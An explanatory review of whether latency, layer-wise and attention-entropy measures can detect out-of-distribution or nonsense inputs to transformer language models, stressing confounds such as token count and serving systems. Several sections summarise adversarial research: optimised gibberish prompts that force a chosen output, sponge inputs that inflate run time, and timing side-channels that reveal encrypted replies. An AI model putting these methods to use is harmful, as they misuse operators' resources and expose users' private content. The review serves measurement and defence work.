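# Whether latency and timing measures reveal out-of-distribution inputs in transformer language models

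## What counts as timing, and what counts as unfamiliar input?

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and estimates which piece of text comes next. People who deploy these models often want a warning when an input differs from the material they prepared for. Methods that try to provide this warning are called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection methods. Many of them use the probability of the text or the location of the model's internal states. Several researchers have proposed using timing as well. If a model processes nonsense or unfamiliar text on a different internal schedule from ordinary text, that difference could be used to flag the input. Testing this proposal requires definitions of "schedule" and "unfamiliar", and the literature contains several of each.

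### From text to a prediction

A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that are often pieces of words. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives "cious", "ing" and "pre" as typical examples. Common words such as "is" often have their own token, and the vocabulary also includes single characters so that the tokeniser can spell out any string. An invented word usually needs several tokens, so five words of gibberish can take more tokens than five words of news.

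The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and typically adds another vector that encodes the token's position. These vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately.

Attention works as follows. From the vector at each position the layer computes a query, a key and a value, each by multiplication with a learned matrix. To update position *t*, it takes the inner product of that position's query *q* with the key *k* of every position up to and including *t*, and converts the results into weights:

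α(u) = exp(q·k(u)/√d) / Σ exp(q·k(v)/√d), with the sum over all positions v ≤ t

Here *d* is the dimension of the key vectors. The weights are positive and add up to one, and the update is the weighted sum of the values. In "The cat that chased the dogs was tired", the position of "was" might put much of its weight on "cat". A mask sets the weight of all later positions to zero, so each position uses information only from itself and earlier positions. Each layer runs several of these attention heads in parallel.

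After the last layer, an output head converts the final vector into the next-token distribution, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal over a text. If three successive tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options.

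### Same token count, same operations

One run of the input through all the layers is a forward pass, and its cost is easy to write down. Take a prompt of T tokens and a model with L layers. Each layer multiplies the vector at each position by matrices whose sizes the designers fixed before training, at some constant cost *a* per token. Attention also compares queries with keys. In the version that Phuong and Hutter write out, it compares all T² pairs and then masks those that look ahead, at a constant cost *b* per pair. The total for the stack is

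L × (aT + bT²)

plus the lookup at the start and the output head at the end, whose cost depends at most on T. The words of the prompt appear nowhere in this expression. No step checks whether the text makes sense and branches on the answer. A line from a newspaper and a string of random tokens of the same length therefore go through the same sequence of multiplications and additions, and only the numbers differ. *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (2026) describes this as a uniform compute budget, in which each token receives exactly L block applications. Length, by contrast, matters a good deal. The cost of attention grows with the square of the sequence length, as *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) explains, so a prompt with twice as many tokens needs four times as many comparisons.

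The argument applies to a single pass over a given prompt in a standard dense transformer, where every token passes through all the weights of every layer. To generate an answer, the model appends each new token to the text and runs again, so the number of passes depends on the answer's length. *Change of Thought* (Mathur, Doan and colleagues, 2025) describes this feedback loop, which chain-of-thought reasoning exploits, as the way a transformer escapes the limits of a single fixed-depth pass. Within one pass, strange text does not make the model do more computation, though the time taken can still vary with hardware and software. A claim that a model takes longer over strange text therefore needs to specify whether it measures operations, seconds or the number of passes.

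### Four clocks

**Wall-clock latency** is elapsed time in seconds. An experimenter might start a timer when a 20-token prompt reaches the processor, stop it when the first output token appears, and repeat the measurement with 20 tokens of nonsense. Under the fixed-computation argument, there is no reason to expect the two times to differ. If they do, the equipment and the procedure are the first things to check, before considering the meaning of the text.

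**Layer time** treats position in the stack of layers as if it were time. The usual tool is the logit lens, which applies the output head to an intermediate layer to get a provisional prediction. For example, when a 24-layer model receives "The capital of France is", its top provisional prediction might keep changing until "Paris" appears at layer 17 and stays. The settling depth, the earliest layer from which the prediction no longer changes, is then 17. Layers 18 to 24 still run in full, so an early settling depth doesn't reduce computation by itself. Other measures in this family don't use predictions. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) summarises an input's trajectory, the sequence of internal states it produces from layer to layer, partly by how much the direction of change shifts between adjacent layers.

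**Token time** treats position in the text as time. In the sentence "Tina is fired by the radius", one could record the surprisal at each token, or how much the internal state changes, and look for a jump at "radius". Two of the nine features in Saghir's study combine layer time and token time by measuring how variation across token positions changes from one layer to the next.

**The number of steps** can serve as a timing measure only in models whose architecture lets it vary. A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers repeatedly, and *LT2* (2026) describes how adaptive computation time, a learned halting rule, lets two tokens in one sequence stop after different numbers of iterations. The idea goes back to Alex Graves's 2016 work on recurrent networks. *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) lists later variants for ordinary transformers,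 including stopping before the last layer (early exit) and choosing which layers to use for each token. Mohammed (2026), in *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers*, added small gates between layers and reports that they cut token-layer operations by 14–23% on character-level text, with less than 0.5% loss of quality. Skipping operations can also shorten the actual running time, which links the step count to measured latency.

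Step counts may not reliably indicate difficulty. *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* notes that a token's difficulty is not directly observable, so it is hard to tell what a model's allocation of steps tracks. Unfamiliar text also need not be difficult in any useful sense, since a random string may contain nothing to work out.

### Kinds of unfamiliar input

"Nonsense" covers inputs that damage ordinary language in very different ways.

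| Kind of input | Example | What remains of ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | "xq7vv kzpLw" | The character set |
| Random tokens | "cious Tuesday pre ing" | Common word pieces |
| Shuffled words | "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the" | Vocabulary and topic |
| Grammatical sentence with invented words | "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" | Grammar, function words, word endings |
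| Sentence with one impossible word | "Every pie knows Eva" | Everything except the fit of one word |
| Text from a new domain | A tax statute, where the reference set is film reviews | Grammar and meaning |
| Machine-optimised gibberish | "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" | Scattered related words, and an effect on the output |

Labels in the literature do not correspond exactly to these rows. For example, *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) uses "Jabberwocky", after Lewis Carroll's poem, for sentences in which pseudowords (letter strings that look like English words but have no meaning) replace real words of the same grammatical category. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for text in which real content words are swapped with others of the same grammatical category. Pseudowords are likely to split into more tokens than real words, so a timing result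 for one kind of Jabberwocky may not apply to the other.

Sentences that researchers wrote to be semantically odd often still make some sense to readers. Olsen and Padó (2026), in *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, took 200 sentences from five datasets of such text and asked people to rate how much sense each made. By their count, raters judged 45.5% to be pure nonsense, and the share fell to 24.5% once a language model had supplied a context. The rating for "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" rose from the bottom of a seven-point scale to 6 when the context described lightning that made the figures in a picture seem to run. Agreement between raters was weak, so the percentages are rough. Still, a study that uses such a dataset as its "nonsense" condition will include many sentences that readers can interpret.

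Text full of invented words can still contain a lot that a model can use. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, replaced most content words in English passages with made-up strings and asked language models to translate the result. Given an altered sports report about an American football trade, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly restored "88 receptions for 884 yards" and the one-year, $12 million deal, though it got the teams wrong. The grammar, the numbers and the few surviving words were enough to identify the subject. These cases are illustrative, and fuller results are still to come.

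Researchers have studied shuffled text for longer. *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar, 2021) tested classifiers from the family of BERT, an early transformer commonly fine-tuned to label text. One task was to decide whether a premise entails, contradicts or is neutral towards a second sentence. When the researchers sorted the second sentence's words alphabetically, the model kept its original answer in 79% of cases, compared with 33% by chance, and its confidence averaged about 95%. People marked 94% of the sorted sentences as invalid. On a sample covering all nine of the study's methods for destroying sentences, people chose the correct label 35% of the time, compared with 77% for intact text.

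The confidence in that experiment is the classifier's confidence in a label when it had to choose one of three, not how probable the model would find the sentence as text. Still, the result shows that a classifier's output can look normal on word salad. Gupta and colleagues caught 58% of the invalid inputs on this task by setting a threshold on confidence, while a model they trained with "invalid" as an extra label caught 97%. However, that model had seen examples of the damage in advance, and a detector for unforeseen inputs can't rely on having such examples.

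Optimised gibberish shows more sharply that a prompt can be improbable and still work. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) tested two sizes of OPT, an openly available model family, on factual questions such as which continent a place belongs to. A search algorithm produced nonsensical five-token prompts that beat prompts written by people, with 43.4% accuracy against 29.5% on the smaller model and 46.1% against 28.8% on the larger. The comparison is somewhat lopsided, since the algorithm tuned its prompts on training examples for each question type. The machine's prompts were also far less probable, with a perplexity of about 41,000 on the smaller model against about 600 for the human ones.

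In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) searched for 20-token strings that would make a chat model produce a sentence chosen beforehand. They succeeded for 40% of Wikipedia sentences with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model and 66% with Vicuna, a chat model of the same size. The optimised strings had an average log-perplexity of 11.7, practically the same as random tokens (11.6) and far above natural prompts (4.1). Probability therefore could not distinguish strings that produced a chosen sentence from random tokens. But removing or replacing a single token broke more than 70% of the working prompts.

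*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence that such strings do not just exploit a quirk of one model. The researchers searched for garbled versions of short passages that two small models could translate back, then gave the garbled text to other models along with plain questions about its content. The passages concerned invented entities, so memorised facts could not help. GPT-4o answered 88% correctly, compared with 98% for the original passages. It also answered 61% correctly when the researchers had only shuffled the words and inserted symbols, so picking out keywords explains a good part of the performance. On short arithmetic problems, where keywords help less, garbling lowered accuracy from 95% to 53%.

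This evidence supports the claim that apparent nonsense can be meaningful to a model. It does not show that such text is probable, and measurements suggest that optimised gibberish is improbable. By contrast, a page that repeats one word is meaningless to the reader, but after a few lines the next token is easy to predict. An experiment that pools these inputs cannot show whether its timing measure responds to lost meaning, broken grammar or low probability.

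### Unfamiliar relative to what?

An input is OOD when it comes from a different distribution than a stated reference set, and in-distribution (ID) when it comes from the reference set. The same sentence can therefore be ID for one reference set and OOD for another. Saghir explicitly uses OOD to mean different from the deployment reference, not absent from the model's training data. In one of that study's tasks, the reference set consists of non-toxic conversations and toxic conversations count as OOD, although the training data of any model trained on web text surely includes plenty of abuse. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same term to sentences made entirely of invented words. A detector that works in one of these settings may not work in the other.

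Researchers can seldom check whether an input is "out of distribution" in the sense many readers will assume, that it never appeared in training. Training sets run to trillions of tokens, developers often keep them private, and a paraphrase or translation can be present where the exact string is missing. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas say they cannot be certain whether a passage from a published paper was in the training data, so they also used the football report on the day it appeared. This guaranteed that the text was new but not that it was a new kind of text, since the model had certainly encountered other football reports.

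Inventing words doesn't guarantee that they are unfamiliar, either. *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a search for nonsense words that would make an image generator draw something coherent. Four of the seven best candidates built from suggestive sounds turned out to resemble real terms. For example, "skogum" resembles the Swedish word for "forest". A stated reference set avoids this problem because anyone can inspect it.

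### Scoring a detector

A timing measure gives each input a score, and the usual summary of how well such scores separate two groups is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-distribution input scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution input, counting ties as one half.

Suppose three ID prompts have settling depths of 10, 12 and 17, and three OOD prompts have depths of 14, 17 and 20. Each of the nine ID-OOD pairs scores 1 point if the OOD prompt has the greater depth and half a point if the depths are equal. The OOD prompt at 14 scores 2 points, the one at 17 scores 2.5, and the one at 20 scores 3. The total is 7.5 out of 9, an AUROC of 0.83.

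An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means that the ranking runs backwards, with ordinary inputs scored as stranger than OOD ones. Reversing the score after seeing the results would turn 0.17 into 0.83, but Saghir objects that choosing the direction from the test labels measures how separable the groups are and does not evaluate the detector as it would have been deployed. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so seconds and the logarithm of seconds give the same result. For the same reason, a high AUROC doesn't show why the order came out as it did. If the OOD prompts happen to contain more tokens, timing may rank them correctly without being sensitive to their content.

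## Does a nonsense prompt take longer to run?

On a standard dense transformer, a nonsense prompt should take no longer than an ordinary prompt with the same number of tokens, if the replies are equally long and the surrounding system skips no computation. These conditions often fail in practice. Published timings of random strings range from slightly faster than natural text to ten times slower, and most of the known causes have little to do with whether the text makes sense.

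### Counting the operations

Applying a matrix of weights to a vector takes one multiplication and about one addition per weight. Horace He's benchmark code in *Strangely, Matrix Multiplications Run Faster When Given "Predictable" Data!* uses the same count, which gives 2mkn operations for multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix. If each token passes through N weights, a prompt of T tokens therefore needs about 2NT operations for the weights alone.

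Attention adds a term for pairs of tokens. In each layer, comparing every query with every key takes about 2T²w operations, where w is the combined width of the attention heads. Forming the weighted sums of the values takes the same number again. With L layers, the total is roughly

2NT + 4LwT²

Software that skips the masked pairs saves about half of the second term.

In a model with 7 billion weights, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, a 20-token line from a newspaper needs 280 billion operations for the weights and 0.2 billion for attention. A string of 20 random tokens needs exactly the same number. If a string of random characters no longer than the newspaper line splits into 45 tokens, it needs about 631 billion operations, 2.25 times as many, but so would 45 tokens of ordinary prose. Attention would need as many operations as the weights only at about 27,000 tokens.

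The time a prompt takes to run doesn't depend only on the number of operations. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) points out that training time also depends on how many bytes the hardware moves and how many separate programs it launches. Both also affect how long a model takes to process a prompt. A GPU (the graphics processor on which most language models run) has to fetch the model's weights from memory whether the prompt has 20 tokens or 45, so the longer prompt may take much less than 2.25 times as long.

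The reply usually affects the total run time more than the prompt does. Each output token needs another pass through the model, although servers normally store the keys and values of earlier tokens so that each new pass processes only one token. If the prompt takes 20 milliseconds and each output token takes 25, a 10-token reply finishes after 0.27 seconds and a 200-token reply after about 5 seconds. Any difference in how long the model took to read the prompt would not be visible in those totals.

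### Where content can still affect the clock

The table lists the main ways a prompt's content can change its running time, assuming the nonsense prompt and the ordinary one have the same number of tokens.

| Route | Effect on a nonsense prompt | What the effect reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Output length | Slower with a longer reply, faster with a shorter one | The model's reply and the rule for stopping it |
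| Prompt caching | Slower than a prompt the server has recently processed, the same as other new text | The serving system |
| Batching and padding | Neither, unless the experimenter groups prompts by type | The serving system and other users' requests |
| Speculative decoding | Slower if the reply is hard to predict, faster if it is formulaic | The serving system and the match between two models |
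| Expert routing | Unknown direction | The model's routing and the placement of its experts |
| Early exit | Slower if the model stops later on nonsense, faster if it stops sooner | The model |
| Input preprocessing | Neither, once token counts match | The software that prepares the input |
| Data-dependent arithmetic on small chips | Unknown direction | The chip and its numerical software |
| GPU power limits | Unknown direction, probably small for a short prompt | The hardware |

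Early exit is the only route that gives the model direct control over how much computation a token receives. For most of the others, an engineer could remove or reverse the timing difference without changing the model's weights.

### More tokens and longer replies

The largest measured effects come from security research. In *Sponge Examples* (2020), Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues searched for inputs that make a neural network use as much time or energy as possible. They also timed random strings, which are closer to nonsense prompts. They ran each kind of text on a GPU, keeping the number of characters constant. The figures below show running time as a multiple of that for natural text.

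| Task | Input size | Random strings | Optimised "sponge" strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammaticality (CoLA) | 15 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| | 50 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 15 | 1.01 | 0.95 |
| | 50 | 1.28 | 1.30 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (WSC) | 15 | 2.02 | 5.51 |
| | 50 | 10.16 | 20.56 |
| Translation, English to French | 15 | 2.51 | 3.89 |
| Translation, English to German | 15 | 1.46 | 24.18 |
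| Translation, English to Russian | 15 | 2.46 | 22.85 |

Nonsense runs slower in most of these rows, but inputs with equal numbers of characters can have different numbers of tokens. In one of the paper's examples, the word "Athazagoraphobia" splits into four tokens, and a single typing error raises that to seven. Shumailov and colleagues attribute the slowdown mainly to these extra input tokens and to longer outputs. The experiment therefore does not show whether random strings would still run slower at equal token counts.

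On the two classification tasks with the shortest inputs, random strings took 8% less time than natural text for grammaticality and practically the same time for entailment. On the grammaticality task, a rule that flagged slow inputs would have flagged natural text over random strings. The researchers caution that such short runs are hard to time accurately on a GPU, so the 8% may be noise.

The gap between random and optimised strings is much wider than the gap between random and natural text for translation into German and Russian, but not into French. When the model translated into German, random strings took 1.46 times as long as natural English, while optimised strings took 24 times as long because the search had found inputs that produce long outputs. In a separate test on Microsoft's Azure translation service, inputs of only 50 characters raised the response time from about 1 millisecond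 to up to 6 seconds, and some of the translations ran to thousands of characters. The service still gave these translations confidence scores above 0.9.

Sponge examples take language models longer to process because they put more tokens through each forward pass and require more passes. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), a later study of attacks on another type of neural network, describes them as inputs that maximise the resources used by a forward pass, which can mislead when applied to language models.

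Nonsense prompts also don't always produce longer replies. A translation model may produce pages of output from a garbled sentence, while a chat model may ask what the user meant. That short reply would take less time to generate than the answers to many sensible questions.

### Speculative decoding and predictable replies

Speculative decoding uses two models to generate text faster. A small draft model proposes several tokens, one after another. The large model then checks all of them in a single pass, which takes much less time than generating them one at a time. It keeps the proposals before the first one it rejects, adds a token of its own, and the process repeats.

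The speed depends on how often the large model accepts the guesses. Suppose that the draft model proposes four tokens per round, that the large model accepts each one with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that it adds one token of its own at the end. The expected number of tokens per round is

1 + p + p² + p³ + p⁴

This gives 4.1 tokens per round when *p* = 0.9 and 1.9 when *p* = 0.5. If each round takes the same time, the predictable reply arrives about twice as fast.

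Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, measured what this kind of shortcut reveals to someone who can see only the timing of encrypted messages. They set up a server with several methods for faster generation and asked it for either the first 50 numbers in order or 50 random numbers. They capped each reply at 150 tokens so that total length would not reveal which request had been made. Token timing identified the request almost perfectly for every method tested.

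Carlini and Nasr compared three releases of OpenAI's GPT-4 by timing the first 100 tokens of replies to easy requests, such as counting from 1 to 100, and harder ones, such as writing a program to test whether a number is prime. The June 2023 release was equally fast on both. A preview version of GPT-4 Turbo was 10% faster on the easy requests, and the April 2024 version was twice as fast on them. They could not tell which technique OpenAI had adopted, but the change between releases suggests that the serving system caused the difference.

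This result is a problem for using latency to detect OOD inputs, because counting and programming are both ordinary requests, yet their latency differed twofold on the April 2024 version. Nonsense prompts might not even be slow. The speed of speculative decoding depends on how predictable the *reply* is, so a stock request for clarification could arrive quickly, while an attempt to continue a random string would probably be slow.

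### Caching, batching and expert routing

With prompt caching, a server keeps the keys and values it computed for an earlier prompt and reuses them when a new prompt begins with the same tokens, so a repeated opening takes less time than a new one. The speedup shows only that the server has recently processed that exact sequence. Even gibberish gets the full speedup the second time someone sends it, while a sensible new paragraph gets none. Shumailov and colleagues suspected some kind of caching at Azure because inputs that had been slow suddenly took an almost constant time.

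Batching can make one prompt take longer than another for reasons unrelated to either. If a server pads every prompt in a batch to the length of the longest, a 20-token prompt that shares a batch with a 500-token prompt has to wait for the padded batch to finish. The delay depends on what other users sent. An experimenter who puts all the nonsense prompts in one batch and all the ordinary prompts in another can accidentally create a consistent timing difference.

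In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a learned router picks a few of them for each token. Tao and colleagues give the example of a layer with 128 experts, of which each token uses four. The number of experts per token is constant, so nonsense doesn't change the operation count. It can change how the operations are distributed across the hardware, however, because some experts receive more tokens than others.

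In that example, a 20-token prompt makes 80 selections in each layer. If every token chose the same four experts, the hardware would need the weights of only those four. If no two tokens shared an expert, it would need the weights of 80, which could take longer to fetch. But sending every token to a few experts can overload the devices that hold them and leave the others idle. A nonsense prompt could therefore run faster or slower, depending on how the router distributes its tokens and where the experts are stored. Early exit and layer skipping, by contrast, change the number of operations, which is why Carlini and Nasr list a layer-skipping method, Mixture of Depths, among the techniques whose timing depends on the data.

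### Before the model and below it

Software that prepares the input can affect how long a model takes to start producing text. In *Shape and Substance*, Hadad and Guri (2026) studied models that process both images and text on a personal computer. Recent models of this type cut an image into a grid that suits its shape and add one reduced view of the whole. A portrait image with a 1 × 2 grid gives three pieces, while a square image with a 2 × 2 grid gives five. In tests with 250 images per category, square images took about 2.3 times as long as images twice as tall as they were wide, and the two groups' times did not overlap.

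This timing signal is very large and reliable, but it reveals the image's shape rather than its content. A square picture of static and a square photograph of a cat give the same number of pieces. When Hadad and Guri also measured the processor's cache, they found traces of content in images of identical shape, but that signal was weaker on a machine with a larger cache. The corresponding step for text is tokenisation, which affects the later running time mainly through the token count.

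The time for basic arithmetic can also depend on the numbers. In *Leaky Nets*, Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021) ran small neural networks on microcontrollers, the simple chips inside household devices. On one, the ATmega328P, the time to multiply two decimal numbers depended on their leading digits. A common operation that sets negative numbers to zero also took fewer steps when the input was positive. An unusual input could therefore change the running time, but these measurements don't show whether it would be longer or shorter. The chips were also far too small to run a large language model.

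On a GPU, the usual reason for value-dependent speed is electrical power. The power that a chip uses for switching is approximately

P = α × C × V² × f

where α measures how much of the circuit switches, C is its capacitance, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. Different numbers make different transistors switch, so α depends on the data. When the card reaches its power limit, the hardware has to lower the frequency. At a constant voltage, a 5% rise in α then forces a drop of about 5% in f, and the same multiplication takes correspondingly longer.

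Several experiments support parts of this account. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, multiplied matrices of one size on an Nvidia A100 and found that power use varied by up to 67% depending only on the values in the matrices. Gregersen, Patel and Choukse, in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, also found notable changes in power when they altered the distribution of the values or the similarity of their bits. *Hot Pixels* (2023) reports that the clock frequency of Apple's M1 graphics processor fell steadily as the number of 1s in each 32-bit value rose from 0 to 32, with a correlation of −0.96.

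*One Simple Trick for Improving the Performance of Energy-Limited Local Inference* (2026) reproduces a slowdown from language-model training using two very large matrix multiplications with a lighter operation between them. When the experimenters replaced every value with zero, the slowdown almost disappeared. Tao and colleagues also report from their work on training that timing depends on the values being processed.

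"Predictable" in the title of He's benchmark refers to the numbers in a matrix, not to the wording of a prompt. A probable sentence does not become a matrix of similar numbers, and random tokens use the same learned vectors as ordinary text, only in a different order. None of these hardware tests compared sensible and nonsensical prompts.

A single large multiplication in *One Simple Trick* takes about 17.6 trillion operations, more than sixty times the total for the 20-token prompt above. A short prompt that runs alone may finish before the power limit has any effect. A busy server that processes many prompts at once is more likely to reach the limit, but the values from one strange prompt are then mixed with those from other prompts.

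### How to measure latency properly

A fair test of the original claim must use prompts with equal token counts and hold the routes above constant across the two groups. The following procedure covers the main sources of error.

1. **Simplify the system.** Use a dense model on one machine, send one prompt at a time, and turn off prompt caching, speculative decoding and early exit. Shumailov and colleagues saw energy and latency differ by up to a factor of 10 between two servers with similar configurations, so both groups of prompts need to run on the same hardware.

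2. **Warm up.** The first runs on a cold machine are unrepresentative. *FinGraV* (2024), a study of GPU power, found that the first few executions of a large matrix multiplication drew so much power that the hardware reduced its clock frequency. Ten warm-up runs preceded the 100 measured ones in *One Simple Trick*. Shumailov and colleagues needed about 30,000 inputs before the temperature settled, so it is better to monitor temperature and clock frequency than to rely on a standard number of runs.

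3. **Synchronise the device.** A program usually hands work to a GPU and continues before the GPU has finished. The timer has to wait for the GPU to complete all earlier work before it starts, and again before it stops. Otherwise it may record only how long the program took to submit the job.

4. **Separate the prompt from the reply.** Record the time for processing the prompt, then the time for each output token. Hadad and Guri took the first figure directly from the software that ran the model. Over a network, the arrival of data is a poor substitute. When Carlini and Nasr tested Claude 3 Opus, the server sometimes put several tokens in one packet, and their method identified only 60% of requests until they corrected for this. After the correction it identified all of them.

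5. **Hold the output length constant.** Generate the same number of tokens for every prompt, even if the model would have stopped earlier. For a test of the forward pass alone, generate none.

6. **Randomise the order.** A GPU speeds up, heats up and slows down again in cycles. If all the ordinary prompts run first, the nonsense prompts may inherit a hotter machine. Shuffling spreads these changes over both groups.

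7. **Repeat the runs and vary the prompts.** Repetition reduces the noise in the timing of one prompt. It does not add evidence about nonsense in general, since a thousand timings of five strings are still evidence about five strings. The analysis should first average the repeats for each prompt and then compare the prompts.

A useful control is to split the ordinary prompts at random into two groups and compare them in the same way. Any difference between these groups shows how large an effect the procedure can produce when the prompts are of the same kind. The experimenter can then turn the serving features back on one at a time to see which ones create a gap between ordinary and nonsense prompts.

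### Latency as a detector

None of the timing studies described here tests wall-clock latency as an OOD detector on a standard transformer with matched token counts, though other studies may have.

The closest thing to a timing-based detector is a defence that Shumailov and colleagues propose against sponge examples. The operator measures how much time or energy natural inputs take, sets a cut-off above that level, and returns an error for any input that exceeds it. This is a sensible way to limit resource use, but as a detector of unfamiliar text it would miss short nonsense and reject long but ordinary requests. Shumailov and colleagues measured large gaps between natural and random strings, but the strings had different token counts, so the gaps don't show how often either error would occur.

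Carlini and Nasr trained classifiers on timing, and some of their results resemble OOD detection. One classifier used the timing and size of the first 400 packets to identify the language of a GPT-4 reply. It was right 49% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten languages. But this classifier, like the one Gupta and colleagues trained to recognise invalid sentences, was trained on examples of every category. The signal was also unstable. For GPT-3.5, a classifier fitted on the first day worked well for weeks and then did no better than guessing, which suggests that OpenAI had changed how it served the model. An operator who relied on latency would have to measure ordinary traffic again after every such change.

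Even a real difference in the forward pass might be too small to use. In a test on an image-recognition network, Shumailov and colleagues found that about 100 observations per group were enough to establish a difference in energy use of around 1.5% on an ordinary processor. On a GPU, the readings had a standard deviation of over 15%. If nonsense prompts ran 1.5% slower on average and single timings were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15%, a large experiment would detect the difference, but the AUROC for a single timing would be only 0.53. If the variation came entirely from independent noise in each run, the operator would have to average about 330 runs of the same prompt to reach 0.9.

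## How do prompt length and tokenisation shift the measures by themselves?

In the latency experiments, extra tokens explained much of the gap between random strings and natural text. Measures of a model's internal activity also depend on the token count, and several respond to particular kinds of token. A nonsense prompt can therefore get an unusual score because of its length or the tokens it contains, rather than its lack of meaning. Attention entropy is the easiest case to analyse because a few lines of algebra show how length affects it.

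### Attention entropy and the number of tokens

If an attention head gives the n tokens it can see the weights p(1) to p(n), its entropy is

H = −Σ p(i) ln p(i)

measured in nats. It is zero when one token gets all the weight and reaches its maximum, ln n, when the head spreads the weight evenly. An even spread over 16 tokens gives 2.77 nats, and an even spread over 64 gives 4.16.

Heads seldom spread their weight evenly, but entropy can rise with length even when they don't. Let w(i) be the attention score of token i, the number that the exponential formula turns into a weight, and suppose that every score lies between −B and B. If Z is the sum of exp(w(j)) over all n tokens, then p(i) = exp(w(i))/Z and ln p(i) = w(i) − ln Z. Substituting this into the definition gives

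H = ln Z − Σ p(i) w(i)

Each of the n terms in Z is at least exp(−B), so ln Z is at least ln n − B. The other term is a weighted average of the scores, which cannot exceed B. Therefore

ln n − 2B ≤ H ≤ ln n

*LM-Infinite* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses this argument to prove that entropy grows without limit as the text gets longer, provided the scores stay bounded. For example, if B = 1, a head's entropy is at least 2.16 nats over 64 tokens and at most 2.08 nats over 8, so it is higher for the longer text whatever the words are. With B = 5, however, the lower bound stays below zero until about 22,000 tokens, so it is uninformative for short prompts.

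In a language model, the token at position t sees only t tokens, and researchers often average the entropy over all positions. For a head that spreads its weight evenly, the average is

(ln 1 + ln 2 + … + ln T) / T = ln(T!) / T

The average is 1.92 nats at T = 16 and 3.21 at T = 64. If every ordinary prompt in an experiment had 16 tokens and every nonsense prompt had 64, this average would separate them with an AUROC of 1, even though the head's attention does not depend on the words.

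### Why dividing by log T may not fix it

Dividing by ln T corrects for prompt length if a head spreads its weight evenly and the measurement comes from the last position only. But many trained heads put most of their weight on the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that in a typical prompt, the 405-billion-parameter Llama model gives almost 80% of its attention to the special token that marks the start of the text. They argue that the sink lets a head do almost nothing by default. In one head they examined, the start token had the smallest value vector, so attending to it barely changed the other tokens.

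Suppose that a head always gives the first token a share s of its weight and spreads the rest evenly over the other T − 1 tokens. Its entropy at the last position is

H = −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s) + (1 − s) ln(T − 1)

Only the last term depends on length. When s = 0.8, entropy grows about a fifth as fast as it does for an even spread, so dividing by ln T overcorrects.

| Head and measurement | H, T = 16 | H, T = 64 | H / ln T, T = 16 | H / ln T, T = 64 |
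|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread, last position | 2.77 | 4.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Even spread, average over positions | 1.92 | 3.21 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 80% on the first token, last position | 1.04 | 1.33 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

After the correction, the longer prompt looks more diffuse in the second row and more concentrated in the third. Dividing the entropy at each position t by ln t before averaging would fix the second row but not the third. Position 1 has to be left out of that average because ln 1 = 0.

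Measurements on trained models confirm both the general rise and the variation between heads. Han and colleagues found that attention entropy in Llama-2, which was trained on segments of about 4,000 tokens, kept rising roughly logarithmically with context length. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding*, plotted entropy by position for two 1.1-billion-parameter models trained on 2,048-token sequences. Entropy began to rise sharply about 10–20% beyond that length, at about the same point as perplexity. In the model without position encoding, some heads levelled off at an entropy of about 1 and others at about 10. Heads in lower layers tended to be more diffuse. If diffuse heads respond more to length, a longer prompt changes how entropy varies across layers as well as its average.

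The curve also differs between models and inputs. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports lower attention entropy in models trained on longer sequences, at every evaluation length tested. In *From Rigid to Dynamic*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) found some heads whose entropy stayed below 0.00001 throughout an input and others whose entropy fluctuated considerably. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a head could be in the first group on one input and the second on another. A length correction fitted to ordinary text may therefore be wrong for nonsense, because nonsense may change which heads respond to length.

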